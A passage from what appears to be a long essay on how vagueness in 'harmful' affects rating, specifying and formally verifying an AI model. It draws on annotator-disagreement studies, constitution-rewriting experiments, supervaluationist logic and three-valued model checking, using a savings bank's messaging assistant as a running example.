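where μⱼ is the true label, βⱼ the effect of the item's difficulty, ρᵢ the rater's stable tendency and σᵢⱼₜ the noise on that occasion. They illustrate the second term with a misleading claim about coffee and depression that two raters both mislabel, twice. An item can thus be difficult without producing any disagreement, so unanimity doesn't prove that a case is clear. Applying the model to "harmful" also requires care with μⱼ, because a supervaluationist denies that a borderline message has a true label. A second version of the model gives each rater an individual truth, which suits differences of values better than hesitation over a shared word.

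### Evidence from repeats, scales and groups

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, argue that researchers should measure each rater's consistency over time as well as the agreement between raters. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count in which only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language processing reported repeat ratings by the same person. One researcher interviewed for that paper pointed out that a rater's understanding of the concept changes as she works. If her repeat ratings all shift in the same direction, the cause may therefore be a change in her threshold rather than carelessness.

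*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of stable disagreement, though on a different subject. Raters compared pairs of language-model responses on a five-point scale, and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. But the correlation between different raters was 0.69 for the responses' form and only 0.45 for their meaning. Carelessness would have made raters less consistent with themselves as well as with each other, so they seem to have had steady but different standards for meaning.

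*DisaBench* (2026) reports a pattern in harm ratings that is close to a shared scale with different thresholds. Four people rated prompts about disability for harmfulness. Their median ratings ranged from 2 to 4, but they ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.99). They agreed much less on whether particular responses were harmful. Agreement beyond chance, on a measure where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.31 and was only 0.09 for responses that express pity. The 0.99 correlation comes from averages over whole categories, so it doesn't show that the raters would rank two pitying responses the same way.

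Comparisons give a finer scale. In *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments, annotators compared four comments at a time for offensiveness. When two comments are nearly equally offensive, people split over which is worse, and that split gives the comments similar scores. To check reliability, the researchers randomly divided the judgments in half 100 times and tested whether both halves gave similar rankings. A bank could place its messages on a scale of harm in the same way before asking anyone to set a threshold.

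Comparing groups of raters requires choosing the right groups. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates each rater's competence and detects when a group consistently answers differently, so it can discount spam without treating a minority view as an error. But *Who and What?* (2026) attributes much of the variation in labels to how individuals react to particular items, which neither the raters' characteristics nor the items explain alone. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) found that mental health experts disagreed about the safety of AI responses because of their different frameworks and norms, not their demographics. The savings bank might learn more by grouping raters by the reasons they give than by age.

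The fourth test, adding facts, helps find the cases that stay borderline even with full information. It follows Charles Sanders Peirce's 1902 definition, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a vague proposition is uncertain because the speaker's habits of language are indeterminate, not because the interpreter is ignorant. Adding a definition did not consistently raise agreement in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017), where 25 people saw a definition of hate speech and 31 did not. Agreement was very low in both groups. The people who saw the definition wanted to ban more of the posts (33% against 18%), so a definition may change verdicts without bringing them closer together.

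### Learning each rater's rules

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) try to work out why raters disagree, using their labels. They describe each conversation by the concepts it contains, such as "model: changing the subject", and fit a small set of rules to each rater's labels. A rule might be that a reply is unsafe if it changes the subject after a false claim. On one test dataset, these rules reproduced 71% to 91% of the labels.

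The method showed, when applied to the DICES ratings, that some raters had misunderstood the task and labelled a conversation unsafe because of what the user wrote. Others thought it unsafe for a chatbot to deflect a harmful remark without objecting, or to ask a friendly question about it. Oesterling and colleagues attribute these last two patterns to the policy's failure to cover either situation. They attribute other differences to raters' values. For example, when a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot responded warmly before changing the subject to Mount Everest, millennial raters tended to call the reply unsafe, while older raters tended to accept it.

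They used all 123 raters, including the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so they may have exaggerated the share of misunderstandings. Their three causes of disagreement (misunderstood tasks, unclear policies and different values) also leave out vagueness. Two raters could understand a clear policy, hold the same values and still hesitate over message B. The rules would miss this hesitation because each concept is either present or absent in a conversation.

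A second version of their method comes closer by giving each concept a weight. It adds up the weights of the concepts present and predicts "unsafe" as the more likely label when the sum passes a cut-off. Two raters with the same weights but different cut-offs would share a scale and differ only in their thresholds. Oesterling and colleagues compared sets of rules in their analysis of the DICES raters, so they did not test how often raters differ in this way.

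### A panel of reasonable interpreters

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) studies the wording of rules instead of the people who apply them. Developers train some AI systems on a "constitution", a list of principles in ordinary language. A principle such as "minimize harm" leaves open whether damage to someone's reputation counts. Courts face the same problem with statutes, and the paper borrows two remedies from law, rewriting the rule and restricting how judges may read it.

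They measure how unclear a rule is by the disagreement among "reasonable interpreters". An interpretation is reasonable if it relies on the rule's text, has legal or practical support and is free of contradictions. For a rule C and a scenario s, let P(y) be the share of interpreters who reach verdict y. The disagreement is the entropy of these shares:

D(s) = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

With two possible verdicts and logarithms to base 2, the entropy of a panel's verdicts is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the panel splits evenly. If the five admissible thresholds for "harmful" were five interpreters, messages A and D would score 0, B (harmful under two thresholds) 0.97 and C (harmful under four) 0.72. A message that is harmful under only one threshold would also score 0.72, because entropy ignores which side is larger. A verifier that must avoid harm should therefore also keep the share of interpreters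 who chose each verdict.

In a study by He and colleagues, five open language models judged whether real conversations from a collection called WildChat complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, including one that asks for "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

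They then took the five rules that caused the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. The models judged each conversation without guidance and under each of 12 interpretive strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly by its text or broadly by its purpose. Judgments without guidance had the highest or nearly the highest entropy for all five rules, so guidance generally helped, but which strategies worked depended on the rule.

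He and colleagues argue that restricting the set of interpretations can never increase entropy. That is true of the maximum possible entropy, but not of the actual entropy. If 12 interpreters split nine to three, the entropy is 0.81. If a restriction leaves six of them, including the three dissenters, the entropy rises to 1. Guidance also affects the standard people agree on. Telling every judge to read "harmful" narrowly might produce agreement on a threshold of 0.60, under which the false deadline in message C is acceptable.

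For the other remedy, one model served as 12 interpreters by judging conversations under each of the 12 strategies in turn. A smaller model rewrote the five rules on which these interpreters disagreed most. In one method, it proposed ten revisions per round, and the program kept the one with the lowest average entropy on a set of difficult conversations. In the other, reinforcement learning rewarded the smaller model for lowering entropy and for staying close to the original text. The table gives the best revisions and their average entropy on 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

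| Original rule (shortened) | Revised rule (shortened) | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect privacy, property and reputation | do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect freedom of thought and expression | contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks | 0.413 | 0.033 |
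| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Most of the seven people who compared the old and new versions saw no substantial change in meaning for these revisions. But the first three revisions replace a duty to do something with a ban on doing the opposite. A soup recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters can disagree about whether it complies with the original rule. The revision removes this doubt by requiring less, since the recipe plainly doesn't condone torture. "Cruelty" is as vague as before, and the entropy may be low only because ordinary conversations rarely involve borderline cases of it.

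Averages can also hide the cases that matter to a proof. An average entropy of 0.027 over 5,000 conversations could mean that the interpreters split evenly on 135 of them and agreed on the rest. He et al. say their general goal is to minimise disagreement in the worst scenario, which is the right goal for a property that must hold in every scenario. But both of their methods minimise an average. They also caution that a more consistent rule may not match what its author intended.

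### Can language models stand in for speakers?

Panels of models can cheaply judge thousands of messages under many instructions. *Data Annotation in the Era of LLMs* (Dror, 2025) presents a statistical test for when a developer may justifiably replace human annotators with a model. Locating borderline cases is harder than predicting the usual label, though, because the models must also disagree where people do. A model that always gave the majority's answer would be an excellent annotator, but its answers could not be used to find where people disagree.

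Model panels may make the borderline region look too narrow. Oesterling and colleagues found that pairs of language models gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of replies about drugs, weapons and banned substances, but they cite earlier work in which models disagreed less than people did on safety tasks. Models may also agree because they share a bias. All five models in He and colleagues' panel tended to interpret rules broadly, which could explain some of their agreement.

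A model's verdict is evidence about the meaning of "harmful" only if it tracks how people use the word. Models are still useful for finding messages worth showing to people. The bank could have a panel of models sort a million possible messages, then pay raters to judge the few hundred on which the models disagree and a random sample of the rest, in case the models agree on something that people dispute.

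### People who accept "tall and not tall"

The theories of vagueness are partly theories about how people talk, so experiments can test them. Several experiments have used borderline contradictions, sentences such as "he is tall and not tall" about a borderline case. Every such sentence is false in classical logic.

In *Contradictions at the borders*, Ripley (2011) showed 149 students seven pairs of a circle and a square, from far apart in the first pair to touching in the last. Each student rated one sentence, such as "The circle is near the square and it isn't near the square", for all seven pairs on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). About half (76) gave ratings that rose towards the middle pairs and then fell. Only 14 answered 1 every time, as someone who rejects all contradictions should.

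Alxatib and Pelletier (2011), in *The Psychology of Vagueness*, showed 76 students a picture of five men between 5′4″ and 6′6″ tall and asked whether four sentences about each were true. For the man of 5′11″, the answers were:

| Sentence | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| He is tall | 46.1% | 44.7% |
| He is not tall | 25.0% | 67.1% |
| He is tall and not tall | 44.7% | 40.8% |
| He is neither tall nor not tall | 53.9% | 42.1% |

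Many more people judged "he is tall" false than judged "he is not tall" true. This fits supervaluationism, on which neither sentence is true of a borderline case. But 44.7% accepted that he was "tall and not tall", which supervaluationism makes false under every precisification. Alxatib and Pelletier's explanation is that hearers normally take "tall" to mean tall under every precisification. Nobody could be both tall and not tall in that sense, so hearers switch to a weaker one, in which each half need only be true under some precisification.

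In fuzzy logic, a borderline contradiction can be at most half true, which suggests that ratings should peak around 4 on Ripley's scale. The highest average rating for any pair was 4.1. But different students gave their highest ratings to different pairs. These maximum ratings averaged 5.3, and the most common was 7. The average curve therefore looked consistent with fuzzy logic even though many of the individual ratings did not. Averaging ratings of harm before looking at each person's could mislead in the same way.

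Epistemicists must explain why people accept a falsehood, and why they do so mainly near the boundary. They might also expect people to admit ignorance, but fewer than one in ten chose "can't tell" for either of the first two sentences about the 5′11″ man. An epistemicist can reply that people can be ignorant without noticing it.

Another explanation is that the threshold shifts in the middle of the sentence. Ripley tested a simple version with sentences that use the vague phrase only once, such as "The circle both is and isn't near the square". Students agreed with these just as much, so "near" doesn't shift the way "you" does when a speaker turns to someone else. This doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which the standard shifts while the reader evaluates each half. Ripley considers that one of the two most plausible explanations, along with his own theory that borderline contradictions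 really are true.

None of these results refutes a theory on its own, since each theory can add an assumption about how people answer questions. A philosopher may also hold that ordinary speakers are wrong about logic. But the results affect how researchers should collect labels. DICES records a message as "safe" when a rater answers "no" to every question, while the experiment suggests that people may deny that a message is harmful without accepting that it is not harmful. "Always not harmful" depends on the second judgment, so researchers should ask raters both whether a message is harmful and whether it is not harmful. They should not discard a rater as careless merely because she finds a message both harmful and not harmful.

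### From ratings to admissible thresholds

One can ask for a threshold directly, as Bonini and colleagues did in an experiment that Alxatib and Pelletier later reanalysed. Some participants gave the smallest height that makes a man tall, and others gave the greatest height at which he is not tall. The averages were about 180 and 162 centimetres, a gap of about 18 centimetres.

For the savings app, one can ask each rater about messages whose place on the scale is known. Let aᵢ be the highest degree of harm at which rater i calls a message clearly not harmful, and bᵢ the lowest at which she calls one clearly harmful. The word "clearly" should prevent most overlaps between the two answers. In Égré's model, adding it shifts the rater's criterion. A threshold t fits her answers if

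aᵢ < t ≤ bᵢ

Suppose the bank considers thresholds in steps of 0.05 and asks three people.

| Rater | Clearly not harmful up to | Clearly harmful from | Thresholds that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.40, 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.55, 0.60 |

No threshold fits all three raters, so requiring unanimity would leave no admissible precisification. If the bank accepts every threshold that fits at least one competent rater, it gets the five thresholds from the running example. The raters must be competent because a single rater who considers the modest suggestion in A harmful would add thresholds below 0.20. The bank therefore needs the obvious cases and repeat ratings to exclude mistakes, and the earlier check for a shared scale to exclude raters measuring something else.

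The number of raters matters most at the lower end of the range, because a verifier that overlooks a low threshold may certify a message that some competent speakers consider harmful. Suppose we draw n raters and one further speaker at random from the same population. By symmetry, the chance that the further speaker has the lowest threshold is 1/(n + 1), assuming no ties. With five raters the chance is one in six, and with 104, as in DICES, it is one in 105. A bank that drops the lowest few thresholds as probable errors loses some of this protection and should report how many it dropped.

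A majority label discards nearly all of this information. Suppose 100 customers have to answer yes or no, and their thresholds are 0.40 for 10 of them, 0.45 for 20, 0.50 for 30, 0.55 for 25 and 0.60 for 15. Then nobody calls A harmful, 30 people call B harmful, 85 call C harmful and everyone calls D harmful. The majority labels are "not harmful" for A and B and "harmful" for C and D, exactly as if the bank had chosen a threshold of 0.50. When people share a scale, the majority's verdict is always that of the median threshold, so a majority vote selects one precisification without anyone having argued for it. A verifier that sees only these labels will certify an assistant that sends B, which 30% of customers consider harmful. (When the questions are logically connected, majority verdicts can even contradict each other.)

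The percentages are worth keeping, but they don't measure the degree of harm or the degree of truth. If every customer's threshold were 0.44, 100% of them would call B harmful, but its degree of harm would still be 0.45.

A majority vote also hides who disagreed. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups had rules that flagged conversations the majority considered safe. They suggest adding these rules to the majority's, so that an objection from any group counts. If the groups share a scale of harm, this resembles using the lowest threshold and is a sensible precaution. But if they have different ideas of harm, every new group can add prohibitions of a new kind, as rival accounts of manipulation do, and the bank would do better to find out what each group objects to.

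## Proving a property under every admissible precisification

The bank now has five thresholds for "harmful", each fitting the answers of at least one competent speaker, and no good reason to prefer one. A verifier can avoid choosing by proving the property for every threshold and certifying the assistant only if all the proofs succeed. According to supervaluationism, if "the assistant never sends a harmful message" holds under every admissible precisification, then it is simply true.

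### Truth without a boundary

*Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (Fine, 1975) describes vagueness as a deficiency of meaning. Fine invents a predicate of whole numbers, "nice", with two rules: a number above 15 is nice, and a number below 13 is not. Neither rule covers 14, so "14 is nice" is neither true nor false, even though someone who knows the rules is not missing any facts about 14. Philosophers call this a truth-value gap. Gaps can have other causes, such as a name that refers to nothing, but people can close a gap caused by deficient meaning by deciding to extend the word's meaning.

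Fine holds that speakers can say something true without first settling on a precise meaning. If a sentence is supertrue (true under every admissible precisification), the choice between precise meanings makes no difference to its truth, and he thinks it would be pedantic to insist on one. "D is harmful" is supertrue. "B is harmful" is false at a threshold of 0.50 and "B is not harmful" is false at 0.40, so neither is supertrue and message B falls into a truth-value gap.

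A supertrue sentence also stays true when people later make the word more precise. Suppose a regulator fixes the threshold at 0.45. A proof that covered all five thresholds still holds, because 0.45 was one of them. A proof for 0.50 alone may not, because a system that meets that threshold could still let message B through. Fine counts this stability in favor of his theory, because a language must be able to grow without overturning what people have already established in it.

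### Penumbral connections

An alternative is to treat "undecided" as a third truth value and extend the usual truth tables to it. In the most commonly used tables, from the logician Stephen Kleene, the values are ordered from false through undecided to true. "And" takes the lower of its two values, "or" takes the higher, and "not" swaps true and false but leaves undecided unchanged.

Fine argues that no truth table for "and" can handle undecided sentences correctly. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red, so that "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both undecided. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, since nothing can be both, but "the blob is pink and the blob is pink" is undecided, since it only repeats itself. A truth table would have to give both sentences the same value, because its result depends only on the values of the two halves, and in each sentence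 both halves are undecided.

Fine calls such logical links between undecided sentences penumbral connections. Some involve two predicates, such as "pink" and "red". Others involve borderline cases of a single predicate. For example, if Herbert counts as bald, so does a man with fewer hairs. Messages B and C are connected in this second way. "B is harmful and C is not" is false under every threshold, because any threshold low enough to include B (0.45) also includes C (0.55). But Kleene's tables leave the sentence undecided, because both halves are undecided.

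This can matter in practice. Suppose the bank adds a program that edits messages before customers receive them, and wants to prove that editing never turns a harmless message into a harmful one:

G (harmful(edited) → harmful(draft))

If the program replaces C with B, the formula requires that if B is harmful, so is C. Kleene's tables again give "undecided", but the formula is true at every threshold as long as editing never raises a message's degree of harm. The bank can prove this without agreeing on which thresholds are admissible. *Fine (1975): Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, a formalisation of the theory in the proof assistant Lean, includes computer-checked proofs of the general facts behind both examples, namely that whatever exceeds a clear case is also a clear case, and that "pink and red" is false under every precisification.

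### True disjunctions without a true half

"B is harmful or B is not harmful" is true at every threshold, so it is supertrue, although neither half is supertrue. Critics object that a true "or" sentence should have at least one true half. The sorites argument makes this objection harder to dismiss. Its premise that a difference of a hundredth never changes whether a message is harmful is false at every threshold. With a threshold of 0.50, for example, a message at 0.49 is not harmful and one at 0.50 is. So it is supertrue that, somewhere on the scale, one message is not harmful while another a hundredth worse is. This sounds like the sharp boundary that supervaluationists wanted to avoid.

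Fine replies that the objection uses "true" in two senses. An "or" sentence that is true under a single precisification must have a true half, but truth in that sense leaves no gaps. Supertruth allows gaps, and a supertrue "or" sentence need not have a supertrue half. He compares vagueness with ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank" is true on one reading and false on the other. "Either John went to the bank or he didn't" is true on both, so nobody has to ask which kind of bank the speaker meant. In the sorites, each threshold puts the boundary between a different pair of messages, so no particular pair marks the boundary at every threshold.

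Fine concedes that "B is harmful or B is not harmful" is still counter-intuitive when B is a borderline case, but he accepts it because he thinks penumbral connections require classical logic. Dorr (2005), in *Supervaluationism*, gives an argument that supports him. If "the patch is both red and pink" is false, the usual rules for negation imply that "the patch is either not red or not pink" is true, even though both halves are borderline. By the same reasoning, anyone who rejects "B is harmful and C is not" has to accept "B is not harmful or C is harmful", although neither half is supertrue.

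This seems a good reply, but it means that one can no longer calculate a sentence's value from the values of its parts. Donnelly (2025), in *Vagueness without truth functionality*, says that this sets supervaluationism apart from other theories of vagueness. An "or" sentence with two undecided halves may be true or undecided, depending on its content. For example, "B is not harmful or C is harmful" is true, while "B is harmful or C is not" is undecided, since it is true at 0.40 but false at 0.50.

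Fine himself has since proposed a different theory, arguing in *The Possibility of Vagueness* (2017) that vagueness concerns how a word applies across a range of cases rather than to any single one. A proof for every admissible threshold can still be useful if supervaluationism is wrong, because an epistemicist can also accept it, provided that the one real threshold is in the admissible range.

### Reasoning with "definitely"

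Logic is classical under each precisification, so every theorem of classical logic is supertrue. Fine concludes that his theory "makes a difference to truth, but not to logic". That conclusion no longer holds if the specification language contains "definitely", where "definitely harmful" means harmful under every admissible precisification.

Like Fine, Rosanna Keefe, who defended supervaluationism in *Theories of Vagueness* (2000), counts an argument as valid if it preserves supertruth. The step from "B is harmful" to "B is definitely harmful" is then valid, because whenever the premise is supertrue, so is the conclusion. Classical logic also allows contraposition, which reverses a valid step and negates both sentences. Here it would lead from the true sentence "B is not definitely harmful" to "B is not harmful", which is not true. A verifier that used contraposition this way would certify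 every borderline message.

Williamson (2018), in *Supervaluationism and good reasoning*, lists conditional proof and proof by contradiction among the rules that fail along with contraposition. He credits Delia Graff Fara with showing that these rules can fail even without words like "definitely", if an argument's quality depends on background facts. For example, given the five thresholds, "B is harmful" is not supertrue, so an argument from it to "A is harmful" cannot lead from a truth to something untrue. But conditional proof would turn that argument into "if B is harmful, then A is harmful", which is false at the 0.40 threshold.

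These are serious problems for a program that reasons directly about supertruth. An engineer can avoid them by fixing one threshold, using classical rules throughout the proof, and generalising over thresholds only at the end.

### Why a majority of precisifications is not enough

Requiring every precisification to agree may seem excessive when most of them do. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat the question as one of voting. Each precisification is a "perspective" that assigns true or false to every sentence, and some rule has to combine these verdicts into one. They give an example with three perspectives and two sentences, φ and ψ:

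| | φ | ψ | φ and ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective 1 | true | true | true |
| Perspective 2 | true | false | false |
| Perspective 3 | false | true | false |
| Majority | true | true | false |
| Supervaluationism | neither | neither | neither |
| Subvaluationism | both | both | both |

An assistant that sends only messages B and C satisfies "always not harmful" exactly when neither message is harmful. Of three reviewers, one could judge only B harmful, another only C, and the third neither, if they weighted the kinds of harm differently and did not all use the same threshold. A verifier that took a majority vote on each message would then pass both, although two of the three reviewers think that the assistant violates the property.

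List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only rule that meets five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of classical verdicts that the perspectives might give.
- Consequence-closed truth: whatever follows logically from true sentences is also true.
- Global unanimity preservation: if all perspectives agree about every sentence, their shared verdicts are the overall verdicts.
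- Sentence-wise independence: the overall verdict on a sentence depends only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence.
- Sensitivity: each perspective can make a difference to the result in at least one situation.

The table shows how the proof works. By independence, whether a sentence is true depends only on which perspectives accept it. A set of perspectives is winning for a sentence if the sentence is true when they accept it and all the others reject it. The same sets turn out to be winning for every sentence. Under majority rule, perspectives 1 and 2 form a winning set, and so do 1 and 3, so φ and ψ are both true. "φ and ψ" must then be true as well, since it follows from them, but only perspective 1 accepts it. Perspective 1 would therefore have to be a winning set by itself.

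The overlap of any two winning sets must also be winning. If there are finitely many perspectives, repeatedly taking overlaps yields a smallest winning set, and a sentence is true exactly when every perspective in that set accepts it. A perspective outside the set would never make a difference, which sensitivity rules out, so the set must contain every perspective. A sentence is therefore true exactly when every perspective accepts it, which is supervaluationism. List and colleagues show that the result also holds for infinitely many perspectives.

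If every sentence must also be true or false, no rule meets all the conditions. Without the sensitivity condition, the only rules left are "dictatorships", in which a single perspective decides everything. List and colleagues connect this with epistemicism, the view that one precisification is correct even if nobody knows which.

Requiring a large majority of precisifications to agree doesn't help much either. To guarantee that the accepted sentences never contradict one another, the required share must exceed (k − 1)/k, where k is the size of the largest inconsistent set of sentences that becomes consistent if any one of them is removed. For an assistant with 99 messages, the 99 sentences of the form "this message is not harmful", together with "at least one of them is harmful", form an inconsistent set of this kind. So k is at least 100, and the verifier would need more than 99% agreement.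 Even then, it might accept that each message is not harmful without accepting that none of them is harmful.

But the theorem may not apply to the savings bank, because it assumes unrestricted domain. If everyone uses the same scale of harm and only the threshold varies, the perspectives line up in order and that assumption fails. List and colleagues prove that majority verdicts are then consistent, because they follow the perspective in the middle. They add that this alignment is a demanding condition, and that there is no reason to expect it when several vague words are involved. Where it does hold, the bank needs a different argument for unanimity. Soundness provides one, because going by the majority of thresholds would let message B through, just as the customers' majority labels did.

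Subvaluationism instead counts a sentence as true if it is true under at least one precisification. "B is harmful" and "B is not harmful" are then both true, but "B is harmful and not harmful" is still false, so the theory does not directly explain why many people accept "he is tall and not tall". A verifier that certified messages as not harmful on this basis would pass C, because C is not harmful at a threshold of 0.60. But the bank could also use subvaluationism to decide what to block, withholding every message that is harmful under at least one threshold. This is the same policy as the supervaluationist one of sending only messages that are not harmful under any threshold.

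### One check for a plain prohibition

Suppose the bank gives financial loss, distress and loss of considered choice equal weights, so that each message has the single degree of harm in the original table. Raising the threshold can only reduce the set of messages that count as harmful. A proof that the assistant satisfies "always not harmful" at 0.40, the lowest threshold, therefore covers the other four as well. If this check fails, a second check at 0.60, the highest, shows whether the assistant violates the property under every threshold.

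| The assistant can send | Check at 0.40 | Check at 0.60 | "Always not harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | passes | passes | true |
| A and B | fails | passes | neither true nor false |
| A, B and C | fails | passes | neither true nor false |
| A and D | fails | fails | false |

The drawback is that the verifier does not certify an assistant that sends A and B, even though B is harmful at only two of the five thresholds. Anyone reporting this result should write that the verifier could not certify the assistant, not that the assistant is harmful.

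### Rules that need every threshold

The shortcut works because "harmful" appears in the formula only under a negation, so a lower threshold always makes the property harder to satisfy. Many real rules also require the assistant to be useful. Suppose staff submit messages to the assistant, which either sends them promptly or holds them back, and the rule is

G ((harmful → hold) ∧ (¬harmful → send))

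Lowering the threshold now makes the first half stricter and the second half easier, so the verifier has to consider the whole range.

| Threshold | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 or 0.45 | send | hold | hold | hold |
| 0.50 or 0.55 | send | send | hold | hold |
| 0.60 | send | send | send | hold |

For B, sending breaks the rule at two thresholds and holding breaks it at three, so neither action complies at every threshold. The same is true of C. But at each threshold some action complies, so "there is a way to treat B that complies with the rule" is supertrue. This has the same form as the disjunction that is supertrue though neither disjunct is. Fine's reply doesn't help in practice here, because the assistant has to either send or hold.

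The verifier should check whether a single policy complies at all five thresholds. If it reverses the quantifiers and checks whether the assistant could comply at each threshold separately, it gets five positive answers but no usable policy. For this rule, no single policy complies at every threshold, so the bank has to add an instruction for borderline messages.

The table has only three rows for five thresholds because some thresholds classify the messages identically. If the messages have n distinct degrees of harm, d₁ < d₂ < … < dₙ, the set of harmful messages changes only when the threshold passes one of these degrees. A threshold of d₁ or less makes all the messages harmful, one above d₁ and up to d₂ makes all but the mildest harmful, and so on, until a threshold above dₙ makes none harmful. There are at most n + 1 classifications, so n + 1 ordinary proofs cover every possible threshold,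 even if the thresholds form a continuous range. The four messages allow five classifications, of which three are possible with thresholds between 0.40 and 0.60. If the bank had a million messages and rounded their degrees to two decimal places, only messages with one of the 20 degrees from 0.40 to 0.59 could be harmful at some admissible thresholds and not at others, so the verifier would need at most 21 proofs.

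Each additional vague word multiplies the number of proofs, so five independent words with 21 classifications each would require 21⁵, or about 4.1 million. The verifier can often avoid most of these, because a word that affects the rule in only one direction needs checking only at its strictest reading. "Promptly" is such a word here, because a message that is prompt on the strictest reading is prompt on all the others.

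A model checker, a program that searches all the trajectories a model allows, can also check every admissible threshold in a single run. The engineer makes the threshold a variable that takes any admissible value at the start and never changes. Since the model checker examines every starting state, the property passes only if it holds for every threshold. This multiplies the size of the model by the number of classifications. If the check fails, the counterexample includes the threshold at which the property failed.

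The certificate should name the thresholds it covers. *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (Bennett and Gomez Alvarez, 2023) describes standpoint logic, which allows this. A standpoint *s* is a set of precisifications that fit someone's point of view, and □ₛφ means φ is true under all of them. If the compliance officer accepts 0.40 and 0.45 and the marketing director accepts 0.55 and 0.60, B is harmful from the officer's standpoint and not harmful from the director's. A bank could prove the property for the officer's standpoint and say so, without claiming that the director agrees.

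### Model checking with unknown labels

Computer scientists have tools for models with a third truth value, though they developed them to handle missing information rather than vagueness. In an ordinary model, a label such as "harmful" is either true or false in each state. In a partial model, it can also be unknown.

*Integrating Topological Proofs with Model Checking to Instrument Iterative Design* (Menghi, Rizzi and Bernasconi, 2018) describes a vacuum-cleaning robot whose designer has not yet decided whether it sucks up dust while moving. The paper's tool classifies the rule "suck only after reaching the cleaning site" as possibly satisfied. It returns a trajectory that would break the rule and the part of the model that makes it possible to satisfy the rule. If a later revision leaves that part unchanged, the designer doesn't need to repeat the analysis.

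Bruns and Godefroid show in *Generalized Model Checking* (2000) that three-valued model checking takes at most two runs of an ordinary model checker. They first rewrite the formula so that "harmful" and "not harmful" become two separate labels. A pessimistic run then treats every unknown label as false, and an optimistic run treats it as true. The property is true if it passes the pessimistic run, false if it fails the optimistic run, and unknown otherwise. For an assistant that sends A and B, "always not harmful" fails the pessimistic run and passes the optimistic one, so the result is "unknown".

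This method returns "unknown" too often. If B's label is unknown, the pessimistic run treats both "B is harmful" and "B is not harmful" as false, so it rejects "B is harmful or B is not harmful". Bruns and Godefroid therefore propose a "thorough semantics". A completion of a partial model replaces every unknown label with true or false. A property is true if it holds in every completion, false if it holds in none, and unknown only if it holds in some completions but not others. This is the supervaluationist definition of truth with completions in place of precisifications. In *Logical Characterizations of Heap Abstractions*, Yorsh, Reps and colleagues use the same idea to analyse how programs store data, and call it "supervaluational".

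Godefroid and Piterman (2008), in *LTL Generalized Model Checking Revisited*, illustrate what the thorough semantics gains over the three-valued check with a program that sets *x* to twice an unknown integer and *y* to another unknown integer. The property requires *y* to be odd after this step, and never to be odd while *x* is even. Since *x* is always even after the step, the property fails whether *y* is odd or even. The property is therefore false under the thorough semantics, but the three-valued check returns "unknown".

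### What the thorough answer costs

Formulas such as "always not harmful" belong to linear temporal logic (LTL). Ordinary LTL model checking is PSPACE-complete, so the memory it needs grows at most polynomially with the length of the formula, although the running time may grow exponentially. Three-valued checking has the same complexity because it consists of two ordinary runs.

Generalized model checking checks whether at least one completion satisfies the property. Bruns and Godefroid concluded that this takes exponential time, but Godefroid and Piterman found an error in the proof and showed that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete in the length of the formula. For a formula of length n, the time can grow like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ, which is 256 for n = 3 and 65,536 for n = 4. The time grows much more slowly with the size of the model, polynomially in general and linearly for safety properties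 such as "always not harmful".

The difficulty arises because a completion must label a state before it is clear which state comes next. In one of Godefroid and Piterman's examples, a state with an unknown label leads either to a state where the label is true or to one where it is false, and the property requires the label to stay the same at the first step. Some choice of the unknown label satisfies the property on each trajectory, but no single choice works for both. The bank had the same problem with message B, since some action complied at each threshold but none complied at all of them.

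The bank can often avoid this computation. To prove that a property holds in every completion, it can build a model that includes all the completed trajectories and run one ordinary check. The harder computation is needed only if that check fails and someone wants to know whether the property is false in every completion or merely unknown. With thresholds, even that takes at most n + 1 ordinary checks, because the verifier can try each classification.

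### What state-by-state completion leaves out

Suppose an engineer labels A as not harmful, D as harmful, and B and C as unknown. There are four ways to fill in the two unknown labels:

| B | C | Thresholds that give these labels |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | harmful | 0.40, 0.45 |
| not harmful | harmful | 0.50, 0.55 |
| not harmful | not harmful | 0.60 |
| harmful | not harmful | none |

Every admissible threshold matches one of the completions, so a property that holds in all completions also holds under all admissible thresholds. The method is therefore sound as long as the labels on A and D are correct at every admissible threshold. But the completion in the last row matches no threshold, because the method fills in each label separately and ignores that C is worse than B. It can even label the same message harmful in one state and not harmful in another.

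The extra completions cause the verifier to miss true properties. The table compares the three methods on the earlier examples.

| Sentence | Three-valued tables | Every completion | Every threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| B is harmful | unknown | unknown | neither |
| B is harmful or B is not harmful | unknown | true | true |
| B is harmful and C is not | unknown | unknown | false |
| If B is harmful, so is C | unknown | unknown | true |

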